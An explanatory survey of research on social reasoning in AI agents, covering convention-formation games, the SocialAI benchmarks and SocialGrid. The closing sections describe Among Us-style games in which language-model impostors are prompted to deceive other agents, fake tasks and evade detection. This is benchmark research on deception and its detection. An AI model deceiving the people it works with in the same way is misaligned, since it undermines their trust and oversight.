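These agents agreed on a name that did not refer to anything. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the lack of connection between the symbols and perception. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents had to link a symbol to something they could see and walk to, which is harder than agreeing on a name.

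### Inventing a code and joining a language

When agents invent a code together, each can adapt to the other. If A says 7 for red and B takes it to mean blue, training can correct either of them, and any code that earns the reward will do. A newcomer to a society that already has a language must learn the code its members use, and they will adapt only a little, if at all.

Chaabouni and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in which they froze speakers whose codes generalised well and trained new listeners from scratch. Compositional codes now had a clear advantage. The correlation between compositionality and the new listener's speed of learning was about 0.87, and it was still about 0.71 for a listener a tenth of the size. The original speaker and listener can manage with an irregular code because they developed it together, but a new listener has to work it out, and regular parts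 make that easier.

The same gap appears between language models and people. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) uses a classic game with tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. One player describes a figure, the other picks it out of a grid of ten, and they swap roles over 50 rounds. Each figure comes up five times, so the players can agree on a name for it.

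| Pair | Correct, first ten rounds | Correct, last ten rounds | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| One person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

People compared the figures to things, such as an ice skater, and soon cut their descriptions to a few words, while GPT-5 kept listing triangles and angles. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to be brief and use comparisons, its messages became as short as a person's. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 then did slightly better but still scored well below pairs of people, so message length was not the main obstacle. Jones and colleagues suspect the two partners see different things in the figures.

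It's also unclear how far the two copies of GPT-5 had reached an agreement. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared real pairs with artificial ones, assembled from rounds that different pairs had played with the same figure. Human partners shared many more words than the artificial pairs did. With GPT-5 there was no detectable difference, so the overlap came from the model's own habits and not from anything the partners had worked out together. The rise from 56% to 99% in Jones and colleagues' game does suggest some learning from feedback, while Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded in 95% of rounds and may have had little left to learn. In both studies, as in Mordatch and Abbeel's, the partners were copies of one network, an advantage that no newcomer to human society has.

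Training can make language models better at adapting to people. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on simulated games to prefer the shortest description that the listener understood. When the model described photographs to people, its descriptions became 41% shorter over a game while success rose. A model trained on success alone became wordier, which suggests that language models, like Mordatch and Abbeel's agents, need some penalty for speaking. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) trained models on examples from television scripts, where characters refer to the same thing more briefly the second time. This shortened their messages by up to 26% in a text-only game. These studies used GPT-5 or older models, so current ones may do better.

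In a simpler game, the model did more of the adapting. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) gave pairs of players an artificial vocabulary of random words, such as "giniwite", for coloured shapes, and let them change it as they played. Pairs made up of a person and Llama 3 70B understood each other about 66% of the time, compared with 80% for two people in their final round. Guessing would give 25%. The mixed pairs' final languages were more like those of human pairs than those of model pairs. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) is closer to a fixed language because its new words come from outside the group. Agents have to connect the words to what they perceive and then agree on them.

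SocialAI is at the far end of this range. In TalkItOut, the phrases and their effects are fixed in advance, and the wizard and guides never adapt their rules to the agent. The agent has to use the room's customary greeting, even if one it invented would be equally sensible. It also meets a speaker who gains nothing by helping, which a shared reward rules out.

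## SocialAI: learning from scripted characters seen in first person

SocialAI puts an agent in a small room with characters whose existing customs it has to work out. Kovač and colleagues released the suite in 2021 and built it on MiniGrid, the grid software behind BabyAI. Research on emergent communication had mostly studied how a group might create a language, but they wanted to study how a newcomer learns to get along in an existing society, as every child has to.

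Kovač and colleagues start from an old disagreement in developmental psychology. Jean Piaget described the child as a "little scientist" who learns mainly by exploring alone. Lev Vygotsky, working in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, held that higher thinking begins between people and only later takes place in one person's mind. For example, a child first counts out loud with an adult and later counts silently. The researchers see Piaget's view in most reinforcement learning, where a lone agent moves around and handles objects, and they built SocialAI to study Vygotsky's.

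This background explains most of the paper's claim that SocialAI is an "arguably harder and richer" setting. The paper criticizes text adventures for giving the agent no body, and the other embodied tests for including little social interaction. In BabyAI and embodied question answering, the only social exchange is a command or question that the agent must respond to, and Mordatch and Abbeel's agents use one abstract symbol at a time. These are mainly reasons to call SocialAI richer, since it includes kinds of interaction that the others leave out, but they don't show that it is harder.

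### Peers and objects

Kovač and colleagues use the term "social affordance" for what a peer, rather than an object, allows someone to do, such as get directions. Social affordances can depend on convention, as when a stranger answers only after a polite greeting, and on the peer's mood, which the asker has to adjust to. A peer can also treat the asker the way the asker treats them.

The meaning of a sentence can also depend on the speaker. "Go to the red door" is useful advice from an honest guide but a reason to rule out the red door if the speaker is a known liar.

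Kovač and colleagues infer that training on social interaction will probably need very different methods from training on objects, such as networks with different built-in biases. Their later experiments only partly support this. The 2021 characters are also much simpler than the people the argument is about, and the researchers list more adaptive characters as a future improvement.

### Three skills

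One of the three skills the suite tests is what Kovač and colleagues call intertwined multimodality, which means mixing speech, movement, looking and listening in an order the agent has to decide for itself. In embodied question answering, the order is always the same. In TalkItOut, the agent looks for a character, walks up to it, speaks, listens, and then may have to repeat this with someone else. Some layouts require less walking. For example, if the honest guide stands beside the right door, the agent can say "Open sesame" right after listening.

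Another is theory of mind, in which Kovač and colleagues include inferring what others intend, recognising that a belief can be false, and imitating. Someone who has watched a friend chop onions can imitate the friend by copying the movements or by chopping onions in their own way.

The remaining skill is learning pragmatic frames, an idea from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. A parent looking at a picture book with a child might point and say "Look, it's a dog", then turn the page and say "Look, it's a cat". Only one slot in the sentence changes, and a child who has learned the frame knows that the new word will be there. Kovač and colleagues also want agents to tell different frames apart, notice when the frame changes, and learn both roles in a frame by playing only one.

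### Six scenes in a small room

The rooms are at most eight cells by eight. The agent has the same view as in BabyAI, except that each cell has a fourth code number for the direction a character is facing. The agent also receives what characters have said to it, with each speaker's name.

The agent speaks by choosing a template and a noun. TalkItOut has four templates and sixteen nouns, so the agent can say "Where is the exit" but also "Where is the fridge", which does not help it. The reward formula is the same as in BabyAI.

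TalkItOut, with its wizard, honest guide and liar, is one of six scenes. The others are Dance, ShowMe, DiverseExit, Help and CoinThief.

In Dance, a dancer says "Look at me!", performs three moves and says "Now repeat my moves!" Each move is a left turn, a right turn or a step forward, and half the time the dancer also says one of four phrases, such as "Shake your body". That gives 15 possible moves and 3,375 possible dances. The agent can try more than once, but the whole episode lasts only 20 time steps.

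In ShowMe, the exit is locked and three switches are on the opposite wall. Once the agent makes eye contact, the other character says "Look at me", presses the right switch and leaves. The door then locks again, and the agent gets one try to open it. A switch looks the same before and after someone presses it, so the agent must have watched where the character went to know which one to press.

DiverseExit has four doors and one character who knows which is correct. The character is one of twelve types, and each type answers only one way of asking. The agent can stand beside the character and poke it, stand beside it without poking, or keep its distance. It can make eye contact or not, and it can ask "Where is the exit" or "Which is the correct door". If the agent's first question uses the wrong one of these twelve combinations, the character won't help for the rest of the episode. The agent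 therefore has to learn over many episodes which combination each type accepts.

In Help, lava divides a room with two locked doors on the right and their switches on the left. One character, the Exiter, chooses a door, and the other, the Helper, opens it with the matching switch. They agree on the door through position and eye contact. Pressing both switches ends the episode without a reward. The agent trains only as the Exiter and then has to act as the Helper.

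A seventh environment, SocialEnv, picks one of the six scenes at random for each episode, so the agent also has to recognise which one it is in.

### A thief who can't see every coin

In CoinThief, six coins lie around the room, and a thief appears in a cell next to the agent. The thief faces the agent, says "Freeze! Give me all your coins!" and also looks to one side. The agent earns a reward if it says exactly how many coins the thief can see, as in "Here is 4", and doesn't have to collect any. The thief sees a five-by-five patch of cells, smaller than the agent's.

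Suppose the thief sees three coins while facing the agent, then turns left and sees two, one of which it had already seen. It has seen four different coins, so the right answer is "Here is 4". An agent gets no reward if it takes the thief's demand literally and says 6, handing over two coins the thief didn't know about. It also gets no reward if it ignores the turn and says 3, or counts the same coin twice and says 5.

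To get to 4, the agent has to know where the coins are, remember both directions in which the thief looked, and know the size of the thief's patch, which nobody tells it. If the agent is facing the thief, the thief is looking past it at a part of the room that the agent can't see. The agent may turn around to check, but moving forward ends the episode. The first-person view adds difficulty that a written list of coins and positions would remove.

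Kovač and colleagues describe the scene as a test of false belief, because the thief wrongly believes that the coins it can see are the only ones. But the agent can succeed by knowing what the thief sees, without considering what the thief believes. In this scene, at least, a security camera that swung to one side could replace the thief without changing the problem.

### What the networks learned

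Kovač and colleagues took the network that Hui and colleagues designed for BabyAI, added an output for speech, and trained it with PPO. They also tested a version with an exploration bonus, an extra reward for hearing or seeing something new. As a control, they trained an "unsocial" version that received no information about the characters. Blind models serve as the same kind of control in embodied question answering.

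They trained each version 16 times on each environment, for 30 million steps a time, and tested it on 500 episodes. These are the average success rates:

| Environment | Standard network | With exploration bonus | Unsocial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkItOut | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| Dance | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| CoinThief | 45% | 47% | 38% |
| DiverseExit | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| ShowMe | 0% | 0% | 0% |
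| Help, in the Helper role | 12% | 11% | 15% |
| SocialEnv | 6% | 8% | Not tested |

In DiverseExit, ShowMe and Help, neither social network did significantly better than the unsocial one, so there is no sign that either used the characters. No network learned to do anything useful in ShowMe, so the zeros there are little evidence about social skill in particular.

The 25% in TalkItOut and DiverseExit is what an agent would get by guessing among the four doors. Reaching even that rate took some learning. In Kovač and colleagues' earlier test of TalkItOut, an agent that acted at random escaped in only 0.2% of episodes, because it had to find a door and then say the right one of 64 phrases.

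But the networks never got far enough for the liar to fool them. An agent that asked one of the two guides at random and believed the answer would escape half the time. It could do better, even without the wizard, because the liar picks its wrong answer anew each time. If the three wrong doors are equally likely, two answers from the liar will contradict each other two times out of three.

In CoinThief, the unsocial network scored 38% without perceiving the thief. Guessing uniformly from 0 to 6 would score about 14%, so some answers must be more common than others, or the layout of the room must provide clues. Being able to perceive the thief added only seven to nine points.

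### Removing the liar, marking the coins and swapping the roles

To find out why the networks failed, Kovač and colleagues ran three case studies, two of them on easier versions of the scenes.

They first removed the lying guide from TalkItOut. The standard network still scored 25%, while the network with the exploration bonus, which had scored 99.6% in the earlier test, solved the room. The standard network's problem was therefore starting a conversation at all. It had to discover by chance that walking up to a stranger and saying "How are you?" helps, whereas the bonus rewarded the other network for each step along the way.

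With the liar back in the room, the bonus didn't help, and in the 2021 benchmark it lowered the score to 12%. Kovač and colleagues conclude that the lying guide makes the scene too socially complex for these networks. That may be right, but the bonus could be part of the problem. With their published settings, the agent earned a bonus of about 1 the first time it heard a reply in an episode and almost nothing for repeats, while completing the task earned at most 1. The honest guide always gives the same answer and the liar can give several, so the agent may have learned to keep questioning the liar to collect more bonuses.

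In one version of CoinThief, the coins that the thief could see were marked, so the agent could count them without working out the thief's view. The standard network's score rose from 45% to 81%, and the score of the network with the bonus from 47% to 75%. Working out what the thief sees therefore accounts for about 36 of the 55 points the standard network had been missing. The remaining 19 must have another cause, perhaps counting or remembering coins that were out of view. This is the clearest of the three results because the marks change only one part of the task, though that part includes remembering the thief's turn as well as taking its perspective.

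In Help, the networks learned the Exiter's role almost perfectly in under two million steps. When Kovač and colleagues moved them to the Helper's side of the lava, the networks succeeded in at most 15% of episodes, and only because agents still acting like an Exiter pressed a switch by chance. This shows that a network can play one role well without learning the other, but the test is harsh because training had rewarded the agent only for leaving through a door and gave it no reason to help someone else leave. A child would probably understand the need to help from the shared goal. Kovač and colleagues call the result unsurprising.

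All three case studies change the other characters or the agent's role among them. None removes the agent's body, for example by putting the same wizard and guides in a text game. The studies support the idea that other characters make a task harder for a network trained from scratch, but they don't show whether a first-person view also makes it harder.

### People in a playroom

Kovač and colleagues single out *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) as closely related to their work. For that study, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind recorded 610,608 short episodes in which pairs of people controlled robots in a 3D playroom full of toys and furniture. One person made up a request and the other carried it out. In one episode, a player asked the other to lift "the object next to the magenta table", probably meaning a toy plane, and the other lifted a blue keyboard, which also counted.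 Agents learned from these recordings to give instructions as well as follow them. The wording and behaviour are much closer to real life than anything in SocialAI, but the study covered only questions and instructions, not play or open conversation. Kovač and colleagues chose simple rooms so that they could include more kinds of social situation. DeepMind (2022) later used similar imitation as the first phase of a longer training method, because untrained agents moved at random and talked nonsense, which made it hard for people to give useful feedback.

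### The SocialAI School

Two years after the benchmark, the group replaced its fixed scenes with a generator. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) describe the generator as a tool for building small social experiments and say they don't intend it as a benchmark. Their peer-reviewed version (2024) has the same title and main results.

Much of the design comes from the work of Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist who compares children with other apes. In Tomasello's account, a baby can follow another person's gaze at about six months. At around nine months, the baby and an adult can look at the same toy while each knows the other is looking at it too, which Tomasello calls joint attention. Joint attention makes it possible to understand pointing. If two people are looking for a ball and one points at a cupboard, the other has to work out that the point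 means "look in there". The same gesture could mean something different in another situation.

In every room of the School, the agent earns its reward by eating an apple. In most of the experiments, it has to use a box, switch, lever, marble, generator or door to get at the apple. There are usually two objects of the same kind, and using the wrong one blocks both. A scripted peer knows which one is right.

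The experimenter chooses how the agent has to approach the peer. It may need to make eye contact, say "Help, please", do both or do nothing. The experimenter also chooses how the peer helps. The peer can point, name a colour, call out "Cold", "Medium", "Warm" or "Hot" as the agent moves, show how to use the object, or fetch the apple itself. Each room can also have an "asocial" version with one object and no peer. These options let researchers change one part of an interaction at a time, which was difficult with the 2021 scenes.

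### Pointing at something new

The pointing experiment is based on a study in which 14-month-old children saw an adult point at one of two boxes and found a toy inside it. Kovač and colleagues used an exploration bonus to train a network in rooms where the peer pointed at one of two boxes, switches, levers, marbles or generators. The network also practised opening a door in a room with one door and no peer. They then tested it in a room with two doors and a peer that pointed at one of them.

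The agent succeeded in 95.2% of training episodes but only 45.2% of the new ones, about the rate expected from choosing a door at random. It had learned what to do when someone points at a box or a lever, but not the general rule of using whatever someone points at. Five kinds of object may have been too few to make that rule worth learning. In Chaabouni and colleagues' signalling games, networks handled new combinations well only after seeing a wide variety of examples.

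Verbal cues produced the same pattern. When the peer named the colour of the right object, the network succeeded in 95.9% of training episodes. When the peer gave feedback from "Cold" to "Hot", average success was 71.4%, but two of the eight training runs fell to zero and the other six averaged about 95%. The skill did not carry over to doors in either case.

Other tests in the School show how a network can fail to learn from its peer. In one, the peer demonstrated how to use an object, and the agent then had to use the object in the same way. Networks with a small exploration bonus ignored the demonstration and learned to use each training object by trial and error, then failed with an object they had never seen. A network with a large bonus focused so much on the peer that it didn't solve even the training rooms.

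In another test, the peer named a random colour before the agent introduced itself and the correct colour afterwards. The network couldn't learn to ignore the early remark. Kovač and colleagues think this is because the early remark was right half the time, which made it very misleading.

Another test, which resembles CoinThief, draws on an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee took food only if a dominant chimpanzee couldn't see it. In the School's version, the agent earns a reward for eating the apple while the peer isn't looking. The network partly learned to do this but stayed below the best possible score.

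### Learning the partner's role

The School also has a fairer version of the Help test. It is based on an experiment in which children and apes learned one role in a two-person task and then switched. Children who had played one role learned the other faster than children new to the task, but apes did not get this advantage.

In the grid version, called MarblePass, one player pushes a marble across the room, and the partner redirects it into a machine that produces two apples. Kovač and colleagues trained networks in the partner's role, then measured how quickly they learned to make the first push. Unlike in Help, they didn't expect the networks to switch roles without practice.

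A network that has played with the marble will learn faster than a beginner just because it knows how marbles move. The comparison was therefore with a network that had trained alone on the same side of the room, with the marble already there.

The network that had trained alone learned the new role slightly faster. Kovač and colleagues suggest that the network trained with a partner had learned to wait for the marble, which slowed it in the new role. Training both networks on six other two-person tasks, in both roles, removed this difference, but the network trained with a partner still had no advantage. There is no evidence from either experiment that it had learned anything about its partner's job, and it apparently treated the partner only as something that makes a marble arrive.

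### Making the lessons easier

Bruner also contributed the idea of scaffolding, in which an adult does the parts of a task that a child can't manage yet and gradually hands them over. For example, an adult teaching a child to build a pyramid from blocks might first build part of it to get the child's attention, then pass blocks for the child to connect, and later only give advice.

Kovač and colleagues tested this on a frame in which the agent had to make eye contact with the peer while saying "Help, please", then follow the calls of "Cold" and "Hot" to the right object, with all six kinds of object. A network that trained only on the full task failed. Another network solved it after first training in a mixture of rooms, some of which needed only eye contact, only the words or no introduction at all. When some of the early rooms also had a peer that fetched the apple, the network learned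 even faster.

None of these networks had an exploration bonus, and all had the same design. This is evidence against the 2021 prediction that social skills would need different kinds of network, at least for learning a set way of asking for help. In a separate test, adding an exploration bonus for language also let a network learn the introduction without scaffolding. It is unclear how far either approach would help with TalkItOut's liar. Better lessons also haven't solved the School's other problem, carrying a skill over to a new situation.

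### GPT-4 in a room made of text

The School can also turn its rooms into text, so a language model can act in them. Each object becomes a short description with its distance from the agent, such as "1 steps in front of you and 1 steps to the left". The peer's speech appears as a line such as "Caretaker: brown". The model replies with "turn left", "turn right", "move forward" or "toggle", which opens a box. If the reply contains none of these, the agent does nothing for that step.

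Kovač and colleagues tested six models in two rooms. AsocialBox has one box with an apple in it and no peer. ColorBoxes has two boxes and a peer, who names the colour of the correct one at the start. The prompt contained five or six complete examples of successful episodes and the last three steps of the current one. The agent had 15 steps to open the box.

| Model | AsocialBox, 10 episodes | ColorBoxes, 20 episodes |
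|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 100% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 5% |
| GPT-3 (text-ada-001) | 90% | 0% |
| BLOOM, 560 million parameters | 10% | 5% |
| Random actions | 0% | 5% |

A model that always reached a box and chose between the two at random would score about 50%, but all the models except GPT-4 scored well below that. Most of them had no trouble with a single box, so they probably often failed to reach and open either box when there were two.

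GPT-4 solved 15 of the 20 episodes. Choosing by coin flip would solve 15 or more about 2% of the time, so the model was probably using the peer's hint. Kovač and colleagues then tested whether it could use this kind of hint with a new object. The examples in the prompt showed a peer naming the colour of doors, levers and other objects, and separately showed the agent opening a single box. GPT-4 had to combine the two, and it solved 11 of 20 episodes.

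Kovač and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was choosing a box at random. It may have been, since coin flips give 11 or more about 41% of the time, but a model that was right 70% of the time would still score 11 or fewer in about one test in nine. Even the drop from 15 to 11 could be chance. If GPT-4 were equally good at both versions, a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. Kovač and colleagues say that they only meant to show how to test language models in the School, and that stronger conclusions need more experiments.

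The text version also removes part of the embodiment. The model still has a position and a heading, and it has to turn and step towards the box. But it doesn't have to recognise objects, because the text names each one and gives its distance. It also doesn't have to find the peer, make eye contact or ask for help, because the peer says the colour at the start of the episode whatever the model does. This makes ColorBoxes almost an instruction-following task. The difference is that the model has to infer from the line "Caretaker: brown" which box to open, instead of being told "open the brown box".

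The School can present the same room as a grid or as text, so it could be used to measure how much difficulty embodiment adds, as ALFWorld does for household chores. These experiments don't provide that comparison, because the trained networks worked in the grid with harder introductions, while the language models read text and had an easier task.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest. They come from models from 2023 and earlier, which had to answer without reasoning step by step. Language models have since come close to solving an easier version of BabyAI, and a current model would probably find ColorBoxes easy. It is harder to predict how one would do in TalkItOut or CoinThief, where it would have to find the peers and work out whom to trust or what they can see. Other groups don't appear to have published language-model results on either suite.

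A high score wouldn't show how the model solved the task. *Building, evaluating and understanding socio-cultural AI* (Kovač, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the School studies, gives the example of GPT-4 editing a picture after the request "Now make it all black". GPT-4 sensibly darkened the scene instead of returning a black rectangle, but it also drew a plant growing out of a book. Kovač thinks it understood the request correctly without reasoning as a person would. That difference would also be hard to detect with SocialAI's scripted peers, since they respond only to what the agent does.

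The most similar newer test, *SocialGrid* (2026), is also set in a grid world, but it was designed for language models from the start and has them move around among other agents.

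## SocialGrid: spotting saboteurs by watching how they move

In SocialGrid, a benchmark from April 2026, the other characters are language models too, unlike the wizard and guides in SocialAI, which follow fixed scripts. Two of them are trying to kill the rest without getting caught. SocialGrid is based on Among Us, a video game in which hidden saboteurs kill crew members who are doing chores on a spaceship. It is built on MiniGrid, the software behind BabyAI.

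### Five crewmates and two impostors

In the default game, seven agents (five crewmates and two impostors) start at random spots in four connected rooms, each ten cells by ten. The impostors know each other's identities, while the crewmates know only how many impostors there are.

Each crewmate has three tasks at stations around the map, which take 3, 8 and 13 button presses. The crewmates win if all the survivors finish their tasks, or if they vote out both impostors. The impostors win if there are as many of them as living crewmates, or if the game reaches 2,500 steps.

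An agent can step in any direction, turn, wait, work on a task, open or close a door, report a body and call a vote. An impostor can also kill a player directly in front of it, but must then wait before killing again. It has no tasks of its own, but its prompt suggests pretending to do some when others are near.

In SocialGrid, agents can have a full or limited view of the map. By default, an agent sees a nine-by-nine patch with itself in the middle, shown as text characters such as "#" for a wall, "C" for a corpse and "P" for a player. Walls block the view, but the agent's heading hardly affects it, so an agent doesn't have to turn round to see who is behind it, as it does in SocialAI.

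The agents vote at least every 200 steps, and whenever someone reports a body or presses the emergency button. Each agent gives every other living player a trust score from 0 (definitely an impostor) to 1 (definitely a crewmate), then names someone to eject or abstains. The player with the most votes is ejected, unless there is a tie.

### A vote without a debate

In earlier versions of Among Us for language models, such as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's *Among Us*, the agents talk as well as act. SocialGrid has no discussion before a vote, though its replay tool shows a short statement beside each vote in which the agent defends itself or accuses someone. The designers list the lack of discussion among the simplifications they would like to remove later.

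The silence also makes SocialGrid a cleaner test of observation. When players can talk, a crewmate may catch an impostor in a contradictory alibi or be talked out of a correct suspicion by a fluent liar, so a detection score reflects both verbal skill and skill at watching. In SocialGrid, a voter has to rely mostly on who stood near the body, who followed whom, and who stayed at a task station without finishing anything.

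The cost is that crewmates can't pool what they know. If one of five sees a kill, it has one vote, and the other four are guessing. (PARTNR and EnactToM, which test cooperation, let partners send messages.)

### Taking navigation out of the test

A language model that can't find its way through a door will see little of the other players, so its bad votes may have nothing to do with social reasoning. SocialGrid therefore includes a planning oracle that works out routes for the agent.

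The oracle uses A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it might pass through, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining, then explores the cell with the lowest total next. As long as the estimate is never too high, the first complete route it finds is the shortest. The oracle finds routes this way to each of the agent's tasks, the emergency button and any visible body.

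On the easy setting, the prompt includes the best next action. On medium, it also includes the predicted result of that action, so the model can check it. On hard, it includes neither. The results "with the oracle" all come from the easy setting.

Without help, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI and the strongest of the eight tested, finished about half its tasks. With the oracle it finished all of them. A planning score, which divides the length of the shortest route by the number of steps the agent took, rose from between 0.1 and 0.3 for most models to between 0.8 and 0.9. (By this definition even a perfect agent can't score 1 on all three tasks, because the step count for the third includes the time it spent on the first two.)

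Models got stuck in different ways. Qwen3-30B spent 3.7% of its steps in stretches of doing nothing, and that share fell to 0.2% with the oracle. GPT-OSS-120B never froze, but it sometimes walked back and forth between the same few cells.

The oracle is meant to suggest actions, so finishing every task with it mainly shows that a model can copy a suggestion. The oracle also gives impostors the shortest path to each crewmate they can see, and the designers found that it increased the impostors' advantage.

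The designers also tried to train navigation directly, putting Qwen3-4B alone in small rooms for 2,500 rounds of reinforcement learning with PPO, but it barely improved. They see this as a sign that spatial reasoning is a fundamental bottleneck, although they also call the experiment a lower bound. The published settings suggest a very small experiment, with 16 steps of experience per round, or about 40,000 in total, whereas the BabyAI networks needed around a million episodes to learn to walk to a named object.

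### Detection at the level of chance

A crewmate in a full game faces six other players, two of whom are impostors, so a random vote is right 33% of the time. In a league of six models that played against each other and against themselves, crewmates' votes were right 29.9% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 70B voted most accurately, at 32%, and Gemma 3 27B least accurately, at 26%. Impostors won about 93% of the games.

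The designers then varied the number of rooms from 4 to 16. Average task performance fell from 0.46 to 0.30, while voting accuracy stayed near 33%. They conclude that poor navigation doesn't explain the poor voting. The oracle results support this, since voting was no better when models had help with navigation. The steady voting accuracy across layouts is weaker evidence, because accuracy was already at chance and had little room to fall. The sample was also small, with three games per model for each layout.

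The 33% baseline for random voting is correct only while everyone is alive. After one crewmate dies, a random vote is right 2/5 of the time, and after two die, 2/4. The designers know this and keep 33% because it is the lowest baseline, which makes failing to beat it more striking. That is reasonable for the 29.9%, but it causes problems in their closer analysis of the votes.

### What 64,184 voters relied on

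The designers sorted 64,184 crewmate votes by searching the models' written reasoning for telltale phrases:

| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of votes | Votes that named an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Surface cues, such as erratic movement | 62.8% | 43.9% |
| A lack of evidence | 15.7% | 32.8% |
| Concrete evidence, such as a kill | 12.5% | 48.2% |
| None of these | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| All votes | 100% | 40.2% |

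The overall 40.2% is well above 29.9%. The table leaves out abstentions, and the league average may count them as misses. If so, that average isn't comparable with 33%, which assumes everyone votes.

Nor does 40.2% show that the models could detect impostors. Suppose a game has one vote with five crewmates alive, one with four and one with three, and neither impostor has been caught. Random voters would be right

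(5 × 2/6 + 4 × 2/5 + 3 × 2/4) / 12 ≈ 39.7%

of the time. The real mix of votes is surely different, but an accuracy of 40% is about what guessing would produce in a game where crewmates keep dying. The 43.9% for surface cues may be chance as well.

The designers conclude that language models rely on shallow cues and can't build up evidence over time. The cues may have come partly from the prompt, which lists erratic movement and closeness to a body as signs of guilt. Of about 20,000 votes, 68% contained the word "erratic", and voters who used it were right about as often as those who didn't. Erratic movement is a poor clue in this game because honest models get stuck in loops and bump into doors.

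The category of concrete evidence is also doubtful. One of its keywords is "vent", because impostors in the original game escape through air vents, but SocialGrid has no action for using one. Voters whose reasons matched that keyword were either remembering the original game or using a word such as "prevent". A search for "kill" would also catch "I saw no kill". Such matches could be why votes counted as citing evidence were wrong about half the time.

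In 46.7% of votes, the crewmate had given at least one impostor a trust score of 0.7 or more, and these votes were correct 33.4% of the time. Accuracy was lower partly because a voter who trusts one impostor has only the other left to catch.

The set-up may also have made it hard for models to accumulate evidence. While moving, a model sees the current scene and its own last five steps, and SocialGrid leaves agents with better memory to future work. Reasoning was also set to "low" for GPT-OSS and turned off for the DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results describe models that were answering quickly, with little record of what they had seen.

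### A baseline that is too easy

The trust scores allow a finer test than the votes. SocialGrid grades them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 for a crewmate, 0 for an impostor), so lower is better. With GPT-OSS-120B as the impostors, most models scored around 0.33, which SocialGrid treats as the random baseline.

An agent would get 0.33 by picking every trust score at random between 0 and 1. It would also get 0.33 by trusting everyone completely, because it would be wrong by 1 about two players in six. Neither is a sensible way of knowing nothing. A crewmate who has seen nothing still knows the rules, so it should put the chance that any given player is an impostor at one-third, which is a trust score of two-thirds. Its Brier score would be

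(4 × (1/3)² + 2 × (2/3)²) / 6 = (4/9 + 8/9) / 6 ≈ 0.22.

Even answering 0.5 for everyone would score 0.25.

A model at 0.33 is therefore doing clearly worse than one that never looks at the other players. Trust scores that strayed from two-thirds by about 0.33 in either direction, with no relation to who was guilty, would produce this result. The models varied their trust scores as if watching the other players had been informative, but it mostly hadn't been. Because the bar is low, a future model that scored 0.25 would look like progress on the designers' chart even if it hadn't detected anybody.

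### The same check on stronger models

All eight models tested in SocialGrid are open, have 14 to 120 billion parameters, and read the scene as text. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, on AmongUs-X, another version of Among Us. Its agents move between 14 named rooms instead of cells, so they hardly need to navigate. They also debate before voting, and the simulator tells them when it can confirm or refute another player's claimed location.

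Each model played against copies of itself. Mirakhor concludes that detection is solved and deception is not. The thesis reports 1 minus the Brier score, so the same check is possible:

| Players | Crewmates' Brier score | Constant guess, everyone alive | Constant guess, one crewmate dead | Games crewmates won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.129 | 0.188 | 0.222 | 93.5% |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.117 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 92.3% |
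| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.251 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 45.6% |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.240 | 65.2% |

With one impostor, the models clearly knew more than they could have learned from the rules alone. With two, as in SocialGrid, they did about as well as a player who always gives the same answer. The two-impostor games are not solved, even with a debate and a simulator that flags lies. These figures are averages over all 21 models, and the best models did better.

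The last column is also relevant to the 93% of games that impostors won in SocialGrid. The designers mostly treat that figure as a measure of how badly the models navigate, but they concede that it may reflect settings such as the time between kills. Mirakhor's results make the second explanation more plausible, because adding one impostor to a game with four crewmates halved the crewmates' win rate with the same models playing. Until someone varies SocialGrid's settings too, its win rates can't show how much of the impostors' success comes from weak crewmates and how much from settings that favor impostors.

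### Games with talk, and games with eyes

Some newer evidence comes from games without a map. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a hidden-role game that consists mostly of talk, and saw them expose conspiracies by reasoning together. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three social games. Its win rate against a much larger model rose from 33% to 81% on those games, and from 39% to 54% on three games it had not trained on. SocialGrid's designers suggest that reliable social reasoning in embodied settings may need a fundamentally new architecture and training approach. He and colleagues' result makes this less likely for social reasoning itself, though their games involve no movement.

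Talking gives players more information, some of it wrong. In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) had three vision-language models play a similar game on a map of ten rooms, with pictures as well as text. They checked what the players said against a log of the game. Even the strongest model got 15.1% of its checkable claims about places wrong. About 45% of accusations were based on something the speaker had seen, 43% on what others had said in the same meeting, and 11.5% on neither. If players in SocialGrid would behave the same way, the lack of talk removes nearly half of the evidence they would normally use.

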